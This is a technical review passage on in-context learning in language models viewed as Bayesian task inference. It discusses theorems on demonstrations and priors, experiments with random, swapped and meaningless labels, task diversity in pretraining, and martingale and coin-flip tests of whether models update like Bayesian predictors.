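With the smallest vocabulary, the 12-layer and 16-layer transformers predicted held-out text equally well, but their accuracy on prompts was 81.2% and 84.7%, respectively. A theory that depends only on the training distribution can't explain such a gap. However, the 95% intervals (±7.1 and ±3.4 points) overlap, and the deeper network had no advantage with the largest vocabulary.

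The results of two changes to the training data support the role of concepts. When all documents came from a single concept, adding demonstrations no longer improved accuracy. In-context learning also failed when the transitions were random, even though the network then saw every possible pair of successive tokens.

With 12 concepts and more predictable transitions, accuracy was lower with a few demonstrations than with none, but adding more could recover the lost accuracy. GPT-3 had shown the same pattern on LAMBADA. Xie and colleagues suggest that the prompt's unnatural structure is distracting at first, which fits a theory in which every delimiter takes away some evidence.

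The effect of demonstration order is harder to reconcile with the theory. Xie and colleagues took ten sets of four demonstrations and tried all 24 orders of each. The accuracy of the 4-layer transformer varied by 10 to 40 percentage points between orders of the same set. If demonstrations are independent given the concept, the product of their likelihoods is the same in any order. Hidden Markov models allow some dependence, but Han and colleagues prove that in a closely related model the Bayesian prediction approaches a weighted vote among the demonstrations' labels. That vote does not depend on order. Han and colleagues write that no existing explanation, including that of Xie and colleagues, accounts for the effect. The 4-layer transformer was also the model that fitted the corpus worst, so part of the variation may come from poor training.

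The same network failed on prompts from five concepts that were not in its training data. This failure agrees with the theorem's requirement that θ* belong to the mixture, but it depends on how many concepts the mixture has. Cagnetta and Christensen trained one-layer transformers on documents with a vocabulary of 64 words. With 32 topics, the network predicted documents on those topics almost as well as possible, but on new topics it did worse than if it had given every word the same probability. With 8,192 topics, it did about equally well on old and new topics, because it estimated word frequencies from the document itself.

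In their theory a network specialises in its training topics once the training tokens far outnumber the parameters that describe those topics. GINC has about ten million tokens, and its five sets of transition probabilities contain only 500 numbers. Networks trained on GINC were probably well past that point, though the two models of text differ too much for an exact comparison.

### Finite numbers of demonstrations

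Theorem 1 describes a limit and gives no number of demonstrations that would be enough. Wies, Levine and Shashua (2023), in *The Learnability of In-Context Learning*, supply one, and they allow any mixture of tasks that meets a few conditions, not just hidden Markov models. They use the framework of probably approximately correct learning, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1984. A task is learnable in this sense if enough demonstrations bring the error within any chosen ε of the best possible, with probability at least 1 − δ. They make four assumptions:

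- After enough pretraining, the model's next-token probabilities are as close as required to those of the training distribution, for any preceding text.
- Under each task, the texts before and after a line break are almost independent. Their joint probability differs from the product of their separate probabilities by a factor between c₁ and 1 ÷ c₁.
- Every token has a probability of at least c₂ after any text.
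- Every task has a prior of at least c₃.

Unlike Xie and colleagues, they let the model differ slightly from the training distribution. But their first assumption covers any preceding text, including prompts unlike anything in training, so it has the same weakness as assuming an exact match.

Lemma 1 in their paper compares a rival with the true task when the divergence KL between them exceeds 8 log(1 ÷ c₁c₂). With probability at least 1 − δ, the likelihood of the prompt under the rival, divided by its likelihood under the true task, is less than

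exp(−(n ÷ 2) × [KL − 8 log(1 ÷ c₁c₂)])

provided that the number of demonstrations satisfies

n > 16 × k² × log²(1 ÷ c₂) × log(1 ÷ δ) ÷ KL²

The proof follows the earlier argument, but replaces the law of large numbers with Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an average of n bounded terms is likely to be from its expected value. The correction of 8 log(1 ÷ c₁c₂) accounts for the imperfect independence of the demonstrations, the inserted line breaks and possible errors in the labels.

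If the best label also leads the others by a sufficient margin, the number of demonstrations needed is polynomial in the length of a demonstration, 1 ÷ KL, and the logarithms of 1 ÷ ε, 1 ÷ δ and 1 ÷ c₁c₂c₃. A small prior therefore adds relatively few demonstrations, because the number depends on the prior only through its logarithm.

The lemma shows that the number of demonstrations required grows slowly, but its constants are too unfavorable to explain why five often work. In a vocabulary of 50 tokens, c₂ can't exceed 1/50, so KL must be greater than 31. A typical demonstration would then favor the true task by odds of more than ten trillion to one. A demonstration of k tokens has a divergence of at most k log(1 ÷ c₂), so the condition on n always requires more than 16 log(1 ÷ δ) demonstrations, or at least 74 for a 1% risk of failure.

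Wies and colleagues prove that their result still holds when the labels in the prompt are flipped at random. Only one of a demonstration's k tokens is the label, and under any task, replacing it changes the demonstration's probability by a factor between c₂ and 1/c₂. A wrong label can shift the posterior toward the wrong task by only a limited amount per demonstration, and the other tokens must provide enough evidence to outweigh that shift. They relate this result to experiments in which random labels barely reduced the accuracy of real models.

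The inputs must therefore be enough to identify the task. If two tasks have the same inputs and differ only in their labels, the divergence between them is at most log(1 ÷ c₂), which is less than an eighth of what the lemma requires. So the lemma can explain how a prompt of film reviews with scrambled labels might still indicate sentiment analysis, but it does not cover the choice between the animal rule and the outdoor rule, where random labels would remove all the evidence.

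### Improbable tasks

How much does it matter if the intended task was rare in training? Azizian and Hasan (2026), in *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, answer this for a Bayes-optimal predictor and almost any prior. Their setting also allows demonstrations to depend on one another. They measure how much a task drawn from the posterior differs from the true task by the Rényi divergence per demonstration, a relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence that is likewise zero when two tasks generate the same data. After n demonstrations, its expected value is at most

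[(1 + ρ) ÷ (1 − ρ)] × log(1 ÷ π(θ*)) ÷ n + O(log n ÷ n)

where π(θ*) is the prior of the true task and ρ is a parameter of the divergence between 0 and 1. The part of the remainder that depends on the prior is negligible next to the first term, so that term shows what an improbable task costs.

For a finite list of tasks, π(θ*) is an ordinary probability. A prior of 10⁻² gives ln(1/π(θ*)) ≈ 4.6 and a prior of 10⁻⁶ gives 13.8, so the rarer task needs about three times as many demonstrations to bring the first term of the bound down to the same size. The ratio for the whole bound is somewhat lower because the rest of the bound is the same for both tasks.

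The exact calculation for two rules gives the same ratio. If each demonstration adds an average of 0.88 to the true rule's log odds, as in AmbiBench with 10% label noise, a true rule with a prior of 10⁻² needs about 5 demonstrations to become as probable as a single rival. A rule ten thousand times rarer, with a prior of 10⁻⁶, needs about 16.

A prior of exactly zero makes the logarithm infinite, but a more general version of the theorem still applies. It substitutes a stand-in task θ₀ with a positive prior and adds a penalty proportional to KL(θ*‖θ₀) ÷ n, where KL is measured over all n demonstrations together. This KL usually grows in proportion to n, so the penalty per demonstration stays constant. Extra demonstrations help the predictor find the best stand-in but can't remove the difference between it and θ*. The trained transformers of Goddard and colleagues avoided this limit only because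 their effective prior was broader than the distribution of their training tasks.

With a short prompt, a common task that roughly fits θ* can be a better stand-in than a rare task that fits it closely. Suppose one candidate has a prior of 10⁻⁶ and differs from the true task by 0.01 per demonstration, while another has a prior of 10⁻² and differs by 0.2. The common candidate gives the smaller bound up to about 48 demonstrations, and the rare one does after that.

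### Heavy-tailed priors

These results favor training distributions that give some probability to unusual tasks. Heavy-tailed distributions do this because their probability falls off slowly far from the center. For a task described by a single number whose true value is ten standard deviations from the mean, log(1 ÷ π) is about 51 under a normal prior. It is about 10 under a Student's t prior with three degrees of freedom and the same variance, which has much heavier tails.

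Azizian and Hasan prove that heavy tails also have a drawback. A heavy-tailed distribution occasionally produces extreme tasks, so a finite training sample represents it less reliably. Their bound on the gap between training error and error on new tasks shrinks as 1/√N, where N is the number of training tasks. For small failure probabilities δ, the bound also contains the factor δ^(−1/q), where q is larger for lighter tails. When δ is 1%, this factor is 10 for a Student's t distribution with three degrees of freedom and about 1.7 for one with ten.

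Azizian and Hasan tested both effects on transformers that learned linear functions from up to 64 demonstrations. When they trained on a new function at every step, light-tailed priors gave the lowest error on functions close to the center of the training distribution, and heavy-tailed priors did better on distant ones. When they reused a small number of functions in training, the heavy-tailed priors lost their advantage on distant functions. Both results agree with the theory, but they measured prediction error rather than the posterior and used only numerical tasks. They suggest that a long tail of rare tasks in text could have similar effects on language models.

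### Queries from a different source

Xie and colleagues show that indistinguishable tasks do little harm, but their proofs average the error only over queries from the same source as the demonstrations. Two tasks that agree on nearly everything from this source will also agree on nearly all of those queries, but they may disagree completely on others.

The writer who always puts animals outdoors and people indoors is the extreme case. The animal rule and the outdoor rule both give the right answer on this writer's queries, so choosing either one causes no error. This writer would never produce "The researcher is in the meadow", and the answer to that query depends only on the prior. This doesn't contradict any of the theorems, because their averages give such a query no weight.

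The theorem of Azizian and Hasan has the same restriction, because the Rényi divergence compares two tasks only on the data that the source produces. The divergence between these two rules is zero, so the posterior can keep 90% of its weight on the animal rule forever and still count as perfect task selection under the theorem. In all these models, "the true task" means the one that generated the demonstrations. When two tasks would have generated the same demonstrations, the models don't represent which one the writer had in mind.

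The restriction is much less serious when the demonstrations separate every rival from the true task. Only the true task then keeps any weight, and the predictor can apply it to unfamiliar queries too. Wies and colleagues, for example, prove their main result for each query on which the best label has a sufficient lead, not only on average. But demonstrations from a narrow source rule out fewer rivals.

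A guarantee on average error carries over to a new source of queries only if the new source overlaps with the original. If no query is more than M times as probable under the new source as under the original, the average error can grow by a factor of at most M. A predictor with a 1% error rate might get everything right except one kind of query that makes up 1% of the original source. For a user who asks only that kind of query, M is 100 and the error rate rises to 100%.

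## Recognising a known task and learning a new one

Brown and colleagues left open whether GPT-3 learns a task from its prompt or recognises one from its training. Pan, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context*, treat these as separate abilities. In task recognition, the model uses the prompt to select a task it acquired in training. In task learning, it acquires from the prompt an input-output rule that training did not supply. Recognition needs only the prompt's inputs and labels, whereas learning depends on how they are paired. Experimenters can therefore separate the two abilities by changing the labels.

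### One prompt with four kinds of labels

Suppose a prompt contains labeled film reviews, including "A wonderful film" and "Dull and far too long", and the query is "I loved every minute".

| Labels | "A wonderful film" | "Dull and far too long" | Answer by recognition | Answer by learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | positive | negative | positive | positive |
| Random | by coin toss | by coin toss | positive | no consistent rule |
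| Swapped | negative | positive | positive | negative |
| Meaningless | foo | bar | foo or bar, by guessing | foo |

With correct labels, both abilities lead to the same answer, so high accuracy doesn't show which one a model used. Swapped labels make them lead to different answers. With meaningless labels, a model may recognise that the reviews call for sentiment analysis, but it can learn which symbol stands for praise only from the demonstrations.

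Random labels are a weak test of whether a model can learn a new task from its examples. If the candidates are the usual sentiment rule and its reverse, about half of the random labels fit each rule. On average, the labels don't change the prior odds between the two rules, so Bayes' rule still gives the usual answer. A model that does well with random labels might still be able to learn the reverse rule from examples that consistently follow it.

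### The label experiments of 2022 and 2023

Min, Lyu and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations*, replaced the correct labels in demonstrations with random ones. They tested six language models with 774 million to 175 billion parameters, using two methods of scoring answers. Each prompt had 16 demonstrations, and the tests covered 26 classification and multiple-choice datasets, though only six for the two largest models. Random labels lowered performance by at most 5 percentage points in nearly all cases, with an average loss of 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

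Other changes hurt performance more. In three of four set-ups, replacing the demonstrated inputs with sentences from an unrelated corpus lowered scores by 3 to 16 points. Replacing the labels with random English words lowered them by 5 to 16 points when the model had to produce the label itself. Min and colleagues concluded that demonstrations help mainly by showing the kind of input, the possible labels and the format, which let the model recognise a task it has already learned. Wies and colleagues later proved that this can work if the inputs identify the task. Some effects were larger than the averages, such as a loss of nearly 14 points for one model on financial news.

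Pan and colleagues added meaningless labels and varied model size and the number of demonstrations. They tested the GPT-3, LLaMA and OPT families on 16 classification datasets. Even "0" turned out to be associated with "negative", so they drew a new assignment of symbols to classes for every prompt.

With random labels, accuracy stayed roughly flat as models grew or prompts got longer. Even a GPT-3 model with 350 million parameters beat chance by about 10 points with eight demonstrations. With meaningless labels, small models gained little from extra demonstrations, but large ones improved steeply. At 16 demonstrations, the largest GPT-3 and OPT models were as accurate with meaningless labels as with correct ones. Accuracy improved more slowly on harder tasks, such as judging whether one sentence follows from another.

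Swapping the labels is the most direct test of whether demonstrations can override a familiar task. In *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, Jerry Wei, Jason Wei and colleagues (2023) gave models 16 demonstrations per class and scored the answers against the usual labels, so a model that followed the swap perfectly would score 0%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 fell from 90.3% with correct labels to 22.5% with all labels swapped. The accuracy of small models hardly changed, and that of the largest GPT-3 model fell only to about chance.

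A strong prior alone can't easily explain why the small models kept following the original rule. If 10% of labels are assumed to be wrong, each swapped label multiplies the odds in favor of the reversed rule by 9, so 32 of them would outweigh prior odds of 10³⁰ to 1 against it. Either these models in effect treated labels as very unreliable, or they failed to pick up which labels went with which inputs at all.

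Instruction tuning strengthened both abilities, but it strengthened recognition more. Wei and colleagues compared Google's PaLM models with instruction-tuned versions called Flan-PaLM. With "foo" and "bar" as labels, the smallest Flan-PaLM beat its PaLM counterpart by 9.6 points. With swapped labels, PaLM's accuracy fell as low as 31%, while no Flan-PaLM model fell clearly below chance.

### Newer models

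Models no longer need to be very large to follow swapped labels. Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, found that this ability increases with size between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters within one recent model family. Results for small models conflict. *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) reports that models of about 1.3 billion parameters learn swapped labels and improve with more demonstrations, while *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that small models cannot flip their labels. Part of the conflict may come from how the ability is measured, since a model can improve on a swapped task long before it follows the swap on most queries.

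The task matters too. In *Fine-Tuned In-Context Learners for Efficient Adaptation* (2025), prompting alone did badly on a navigation puzzle when "yes" and "no" were swapped, and fine-tuning did much better. In *Seeing the Unseen* (2026), which is about detecting illicit advertising, models in one setting eventually did as well with swapped or meaningless labels as with the original ones, but in another setting they never did as well with meaningless labels.

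Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026), in *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, tested Llama-3.3-70B on reports of political violence, using the labeled reports most similar to each query as demonstrations. Reassigning the demonstrations' labels cut the model's agreement with the original labels from about 0.8 to 0.40 on a scale from 0 to 1. But a model can follow demonstrations without learning much of a rule. For the smaller Mistral-7B, a simple vote among the demonstrations' labels recovered 74% to 93% of the benefit of demonstrations on two of three datasets.

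Inference over tasks can also explain a result from *In-Context Fixation* (Ming Liu, 2026). Liu gave models eight demonstrations that labelled descriptions of cats and dogs with a mix of "foo", "bar", "vex", "nit" and "orb". Four models gave these five words 42% to 67% of the probability and "dog" less than 0.2%. Liu argues that a Bayesian predictor should have treated such varied nonsense as uninformative. But eight such labels practically rule out the task of naming the animal, because each would be almost impossible under that task. That leaves some unknown rule with made-up words as outputs, so spreading the probability over those words is a sensible response.

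Pan and colleagues suspected that a model that uses meaningless labels correctly might be mapping them to concepts from pretraining, which would make this an advanced form of recognition. The circuit that Gao and Gao traced in three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters supports this. It consists of attention heads, the parts of a network that move information between positions in the text. After each demonstration, some heads store the class of the sentence, such as praise or complaint, at the position of its label. At the query, other heads compare the new sentence's class with the stored ones and copy the matching labels. The model learned to distinguish praise from complaint in pretraining, and it learns from the prompt only which label stands for each.

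Learning a new skill from a prompt is harder than learning a new pair of labels. *LittleLearner* (2026) describes a 5-billion-parameter model trained only on material up to elementary-school level. Worked solutions in the prompt modestly improved its performance on math problems within that level but not on problems beyond it, although its answers became more like the examples in style. This result comes from a single, rather small model.

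*Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning via Attention* (2025) attributes recognising a known task and learning a new one to different attention heads. In *Investigating the Pre-Training Dynamics of In-Context Learning*, Wang, Tang and colleagues (2024) found that the two abilities compete during pretraining, and that stronger competition correlates with worse in-context learning.

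### Choosing a group of tasks and adjusting within it

Lin and Lee (2024) show in *Dual Operating Modes of In-Context Learning* that a single Bayesian predictor can both recognise a known task and learn a new one. Their training tasks are linear functions that come in groups. Each group has a share of the training data, a typical kind of input, and a centre around which the weights of its functions vary. After some demonstrations, the posterior still consists of groups, but Bayes' rule has reweighted them by how well each predicts the demonstrations and shifted each centre towards the weights that best fit the demonstrations.

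With a single weight and inputs of +1 or −1, a group's centre w moves after k demonstrations to

(w + k × δ × ŵ) ÷ (1 + k × δ)

where ŵ is the best-fitting weight and δ is the variance of weights within a group divided by the variance of the label noise. The predictor averages the shifted centres, using the groups' new shares.

Suppose two equally common groups have centres at +1 and −1. The variance within each is 0.025 and the noise variance is 0.25, so δ is 0.1. The demonstrations follow a function with a weight of 0.2, which is unusual for either group, and the inputs don't favour either one.

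| Demonstrations | Share of the +1 group | Its shifted centre | Predicted weight | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 94% | 0.87 | 0.76 | 0.56 |
| 10 | over 99% | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| 30 | over 99% | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 100 | over 99% | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.07 |

Without demonstrations, the two groups cancel out and the prediction happens to be fairly good. Two demonstrations are enough to select the +1 group, which is closer to the truth than the −1 group but further from it than the original average, so the error almost triples. Shifting then slowly reduces the error, which takes 30 demonstrations to return to its original level.

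Lin and Lee prove that the error rises at first if tasks vary little enough within groups and the group that best matches the demonstrations predicts worse than the prior average. They suggest this explains GPT-3's drop in performance on LAMBADA with a single demonstration, which Xie and colleagues had attributed to the distracting format of prompts. Both explanations are possible, since the LAMBADA result doesn't show which task GPT-3 had selected.

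In another of their examples, they gave GPT-3.5 the question "What is the color of apple?" with its Korean translation, followed by "What is the color of banana?" Instead of translating the second question, the model answered it, replying in Korean that bananas are yellow. The inputs were questions, and answering questions is a very common task.

The model also predicts that random labels will hurt performance when the prompt contains many demonstrations. A few demonstrations select the right group through their inputs, whatever the labels, but with many the predictor starts to fit the random labels. Min and colleagues had used at most 32 demonstrations. When Lin and Lee extended the experiment to longer prompts with newer models, error rates under random labels did rise.

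### How training sets the prior

These calculations take the prior as given, but a real model has to learn it from a finite set of training tasks. In *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression*, Raventós, Paul and colleagues (2023) measured which prior a model learns. They trained transformers to infer linear functions with eight hidden weights from up to 16 noisy examples. They drew the training functions from a single normal distribution and varied the number of different functions, up to about a million.

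They compared the transformers with two Bayesian predictors. A memorising predictor has only the training functions in its prior. It averages their weights, giving each function a factor of exp(−S ÷ 2σ²), where S is its total squared error on the demonstrations and σ² is the noise variance. A generalising predictor has the whole normal distribution as its prior, which leads to a standard method called ridge regression:

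ŵ = (XᵀX + σ²I)⁻¹Xᵀy

Here X contains the demonstrated inputs, y contains the outputs, and I is the identity matrix. The memorising predictor has the lowest possible error on the training tasks, so a network that minimised its training error would match it.

With up to about 64 training functions, the transformers matched the memorising predictor and failed on new functions. With more functions, they moved towards ridge regression. The effect of further training reversed between 16,384 and 32,768 functions. Below this threshold, more examples of each function moved the network towards the memorising predictor, and above it, towards ridge regression, even though this meant a higher training error. At 32,768 functions, the standard training run included about 3,900 sequences for each function, so the network had plenty of opportunity to learn them individually.

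A smaller transformer had its threshold between 2,048 and 4,096 functions. The threshold grew only in proportion to the number of weights in each function, from roughly 16,000 functions for 8 weights to roughly 33,000 for 16 and 66,000 for 32. Weight decay, a penalty on large network weights, lowered the threshold.

Raventós and colleagues call the result non-Bayesian because the network departs from the best predictor for its training tasks. Wurgaft, Lubana and colleagues (2025), in *In-Context Learning Strategies Emerge Rationally*, explain it by applying Bayes' rule one level higher, to the two predictors themselves. They model a network's output as a weighted average of the memorising and generalising predictions, with these log odds in favor of memorising:

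γ × N^(1−α) × ΔL − ln 2 × (K_M^β − K_G^β)

N is the number of training steps, and ΔL is how much lower the memorising predictor's error is on the training tasks. K_M and K_G are the complexities of the two predictors, which the researchers estimate by compressing their code and data. α, β and γ are constants they fit to the network's behavior.

Ridge regression needs only one formula however many tasks there are, while the memorising predictor has to store every task. Early in training, the complexity term dominates and the network generalises to new tasks. As N grows, the memorising predictor's better fit can outweigh its complexity, and the network loses this ability. With more training tasks, the memorising predictor is more complex and its advantage in fit is smaller, so the switch happens later.

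Wurgaft and colleagues tested this on linear regression, classification and predicting draws from urns of colored balls. For the urns, the memorising predictor is limited to urns from training, while the generalising one uses the proportions of colors drawn so far, adjusted slightly towards equal proportions. With three constants for 11 training runs, the formula closely predicted the networks' outputs. Over many variants, the average R² was 0.97 for regression, agreement was 0.92 for classification, and the rank correlation was 0.97 for urns. They fitted and tested the formula on sequences from training tasks, so its accuracy on new tasks is still unknown.

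The two groups disagree about what happens above the threshold. Raventós and colleagues found the same threshold when they trained four times as long. Wurgaft and colleagues saw networks shift slowly towards memorising even with many tasks. In their formula, the time before the switch grows faster than linearly with the number of tasks, and becomes infinite if the two predictors' errors become equal. Cagnetta and Christensen likewise derive that a network generalises before it specialises, and does so for longer when there are more topics. *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026) hypothesises a critical number of tasks above which a network never switches to memorising, but a training run of realistic length cannot distinguish this from a very late switch.

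Nobody has a comparable count of the tasks in a language model's training text. But the experiments show that a model's effective prior depends on the variety of its training tasks, the length of training and the size of the network, as well as how common each task was.

### Answering with a familiar task

If a prompt demonstrates an unusual task, a more common one that resembles it can win. Lin and Lee observed this with GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, using demonstrations of a biased form of addition. The table gives the share of answers that matched each rule:

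| Demonstrations | Ordinary addition | Biased addition |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25.0% | 0.0% |
| 1 | 63.8% | 1.7% |
| 2 | 66.1% | 4.1% |
| 4 | 50.7% | 39.5% |
| 8 | 20.7% | 75.6% |
| 16 | 14.9% | 83.2% |

GPT-4 used the first two demonstrations mostly to identify the task as arithmetic. It then applied ordinary addition, even though the examples showed different results. More demonstrations corrected this mistake because each one was evidence against ordinary addition.

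That correction is missing when the familiar task fits the demonstrations just as well as the intended task does. Suppose a writer wants to label film reviews by whether they praise the acting, but every review in the prompt is either positive about both the acting and the film or negative about both. Ordinary sentiment analysis then also fits every label, and because it is much more common in text, it remains the more probable task however many such reviews the prompt contains.

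## Do trained models infer tasks as Bayes' rule prescribes?

The prediction that ordinary sentiment analysis stays more probable assumes that a language model weighs tasks by their prior and their fit to the prompt. The argument for this assumption, which Xie and colleagues made for their artificial documents, has three premises:

1. Training text is distributed as a mixture over latent tasks.
2. The trained model reproduces the conditional probabilities of that distribution, even for unusual prompts.
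3. The conditional probabilities of a mixture are averages over tasks, weighted by the posterior.

If all three are true, the model's output for any prompt is a posterior-weighted average over tasks.

### What the premises assert

The statement about averages is a theorem. With π(t) for the prior of task t, x for the prompt and y for the output,

p(y | x) = p(x, y) ÷ p(x) = Σ π(t) p(x | t) p(y | x, t) ÷ Σ π(t) p(x | t)

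By Bayes' rule, the posterior of t is π(t) p(x | t) divided by the sum in the denominator. The derivation holds for every mixture and uses no facts about neural networks.

Calling training text a mixture explains little until someone specifies the tasks. If we treat the whole corpus as the product of a single task, the posterior never changes. If we treat every document as its own task, inferring the task means finding the training documents that begin like the prompt. The argument is valid in both cases, but we learn nothing from it about translation or sentiment analysis.

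Theorists usually make the premise precise by assuming that demonstrations are independent once the task is fixed. In *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) point out that, by de Finetti's theorem, this is equivalent to assuming that the demonstrations are exchangeable, meaning that reordering them never changes their joint probability. Researchers can test whether a model's predictions are exchangeable.

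Whether a trained model reproduces the conditional probabilities is an empirical matter, and a low training loss doesn't settle it. The amount by which a model's loss exceeds the minimum is

Σ p(context) × KL(true distribution ‖ model's distribution)

summed over contexts. Suppose one context in a million is a list of labeled examples, and the model gives the right label there a probability below 1%, for a divergence of 5. The average loss rises by only 0.000005. *Learning Source Structure* (2026) likewise notes that good average loss alone can't establish Bayesian behavior.

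People who call a model Bayesian may mean that its outputs fit a Bayesian formula, that it computes a posterior internally, or that it starts from the right prior. A model can meet one of these standards and fail the others. For example, a large enough lookup table could fit the formula without computing a posterior, and a program could apply Bayes' rule correctly to the wrong prior.

### Contexts with several continuations

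Some conditional probabilities are harder to learn than others, even with plenty of training examples. In *Language models suffer from a curse of ambiguity*, Zucchet, Lee and Linderman (2026) call a context ambiguous if many tokens could come next. After "the cat sat on the", for instance, "mat", "floor" and "couch" are all reasonable. They analyse the last layer of a language model, which turns an embedding (a list of h numbers representing the context) into probabilities for the d tokens in the vocabulary. In their analysis, each context has k equally likely continuations.

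The number of contexts this layer can store is proportional to h × d ÷ k, so a context with ten continuations takes about ten times as much capacity as a context with one. The embedding also has to be longer, because h must be at least 2k to represent every distribution of this kind, even if the rest of the network supplies ideal embeddings.

More continuations also slow down learning. After a training time t, the divergence from the true distribution is approximately

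log(d ÷ k) − t ÷ k early in training, and k(d − k) ÷ (t × d) late in training.

With ten continuations, the divergence at first falls a tenth as fast as with one, and late in training it is still almost ten times as large. The training text also adds noise, because each occurrence of a context shows only one of its continuations. With k continuations, this noise leaves an error proportional to (k − 1) ÷ k, which is zero for one continuation and half its maximum for two. Zucchet and colleagues found the same signs of difficulty in controlled artificial tasks and in language models trained on real text.

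They use "ambiguity" to mean uncertainty about the next token rather than about the task. Both are uncertain when the tasks consistent with the prompt give different answers to the query, as in the example of the researcher in the meadow, where X and Y should each have a probability of 0.5. With only two labels, the required embedding length is easy to meet, but sampling noise remains a problem. A prompt that leaves an open-ended task undetermined would be harder still. The second premise is therefore least secure for the prompts where averaging over the posterior matters most. The analysis doesn't predict which task the errors will favor.

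### Networks trained on a known mixture

If researchers build the mixture themselves, they can compare a network with the exact Bayesian answer. Panwar, Ahuja and Goyal (2023), in *In-Context Learning Through the Bayesian Prism*, trained a 12-layer transformer on linear functions with ten weights. The functions came from two equally common groups. The first weight was always 3 in one group and always −3 in the other, and the remaining nine came from a standard normal distribution. The optimal predictor is

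β₁ × (best prediction for group 1) + β₂ × (best prediction for group 2)

where β₁ and β₂ are the groups' posterior probabilities.

A single demonstration gives strong evidence about the group. If the first input number is 1 and the squares of the other nine add up to 9, the average for that sum, the demonstration adds an average of 2 to the log odds of the right group, which corresponds to multiplying the odds by about 7. Determining the other nine weights takes more demonstrations.

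The transformer's errors almost exactly matched those of the optimal predictor, and both reached zero after ten demonstrations. Two predictors can have the same average error but disagree on individual queries, so Panwar and colleagues also solved for the weights implied by the transformer's predictions on 20 inputs. These weights were almost identical to the optimal predictor's for every number of demonstrations.

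Panwar and colleagues take this as a challenge to the idea that a model first recognises the task and then solves it, since the formula does both at once. But we can't tell from outputs alone whether the model works in two steps, because a network that first calculated β₁ and β₂ and then combined two separate solutions would give the same predictions.

The same study also tested whether transformers have a built-in preference for simple functions. When all frequencies of a wave-like function were equally common in training, the network showed no preference among those that fit the prompt, but it favored low frequencies when they dominated the training data. So the preference came from the training distribution, as the Bayesian account predicts.

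Panwar and colleagues found that transformers trained on mixtures that included decision trees or small neural networks did about as well as transformers trained on a single function class. On function classes absent from training, networks departed from the Bayesian predictor and sometimes generalised better than it did, much as Raventós and colleagues found when task diversity exceeded their threshold.

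### The martingale test

Nobody can write down the training mixture of a language model, so researchers test these models for properties that every Bayesian predictor must have. Falck and colleagues tested for the martingale property, which requires that a prediction stay the same, on average, when the predictor generates further data and conditions on it.

Suppose a coin has an unknown bias, all biases are equally probable beforehand, and three flips have given two heads and one tail. The Bayesian probability of heads is (number of heads + 1) ÷ (number of flips + 2), or 3/5. Now let the predictor make up the fourth flip from its own probabilities and then predict the fifth. With probability 3/5 it makes up a head, and its next prediction is 4/6. With probability 2/5 it makes up a tail, and its next prediction is 3/6. The average is

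3/5 × 4/6 + 2/5 × 3/6 = 3/5

as before. A predictor that instead moved to 0.8 after a made-up head and stayed at 0.6 after a made-up tail would average 0.72. It would have become more confident of heads without seeing another flip. Falck and colleagues call this an introspective hallucination.

They tested Llama 2, Mistral and several GPT models up to GPT-4. In the coin test, each model saw 50 flips and repeatedly generated either 25 or 100 more. With 25 generated flips, most models stayed within the range expected of a Bayesian predictor, though GPT-4 fell outside it for two of the three biases. Violations were more frequent with 100. On normally distributed numbers, every model except GPT-3.5 clearly failed the main test. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 also deviated on invented patient records that listed a symptom and a disease.

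Falck and colleagues conclude that these results falsify the hypothesis that in-context learning is Bayesian. The results do falsify the exact version, but an approximate version is harder to rule out because small errors accumulate as a model generates data. If a model has a 1% chance of going off course at each step, it does so in 22% of 25-step runs and 63% of 100-step runs. Falck and colleagues discuss this problem and rely mainly on the shorter runs because of it. They also suggest that instruction tuning may have made GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 worse at the coin test than the largest GPT-3.

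The objection holds, although the models tested are now old. *Everything Is Prediction*, a 2026 review of Bayesian ideas in machine learning, still describes language models as only partly passing such tests, citing their sensitivity to the order of examples.

### Coin flips and forgetting

In *Enough Coin Flips Can Make LLMs Act Bayesian*, Gupta, Corona and colleagues (2025) reach a more favorable conclusion with a similar task. They read the probabilities of "heads" and "tails" directly from open models with up to 12 billion parameters. Across 50 wordings of the prompt, every model favored heads before seeing any flips. Telling models without instruction tuning that the coin was biased had little effect, and they still gave heads a probability of roughly 60% to 80%. Showing them three flips improved their estimates substantially, although 100 flips did not remove the error entirely. Larger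 models did no better than smaller ones.

To study the updates, they showed models 50 flips of a coin that landed heads 75% of the time, followed by 50 from one that did so 25% of the time. Ordinary Bayesian updating adds 1 to a running count of heads or tails after each flip. It fitted the models poorly, so Gupta and colleagues allowed for forgetting by multiplying both counts by a factor γ before adding the new flip:

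heads count ← γ × heads count + 1 if the flip is heads, otherwise γ × heads count

The same rule applies to tails, and the predicted probability of heads is heads' share of the total. When γ = 1, there is no decay.

| Model | Best-fitting γ | Weight of the latest flip in a long sequence |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B Instruct | 0.91 | 9% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.88 | 12% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.69 | 31% |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 0.47 | 53% |
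| OLMoE 7B | 0.33 | 67% |

The last column follows from the formula, because the total count settles at 1 ÷ (1 − γ). Without forgetting, the hundredth flip would have a weight of about 1%. Gupta and colleagues describe the models as making local Bayesian updates with a slight discount, but the discount is severe for several of them, including Llama Instruct, where a single flip accounts for more than half of the estimate.

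This rule passes the martingale test exactly for any γ. A made-up flip moves the estimate up or down, and the moves cancel on average. The order of the flips still matters, so the rule isn't exchangeable. Passing the test therefore doesn't show that a model treats the coin as having one fixed bias.

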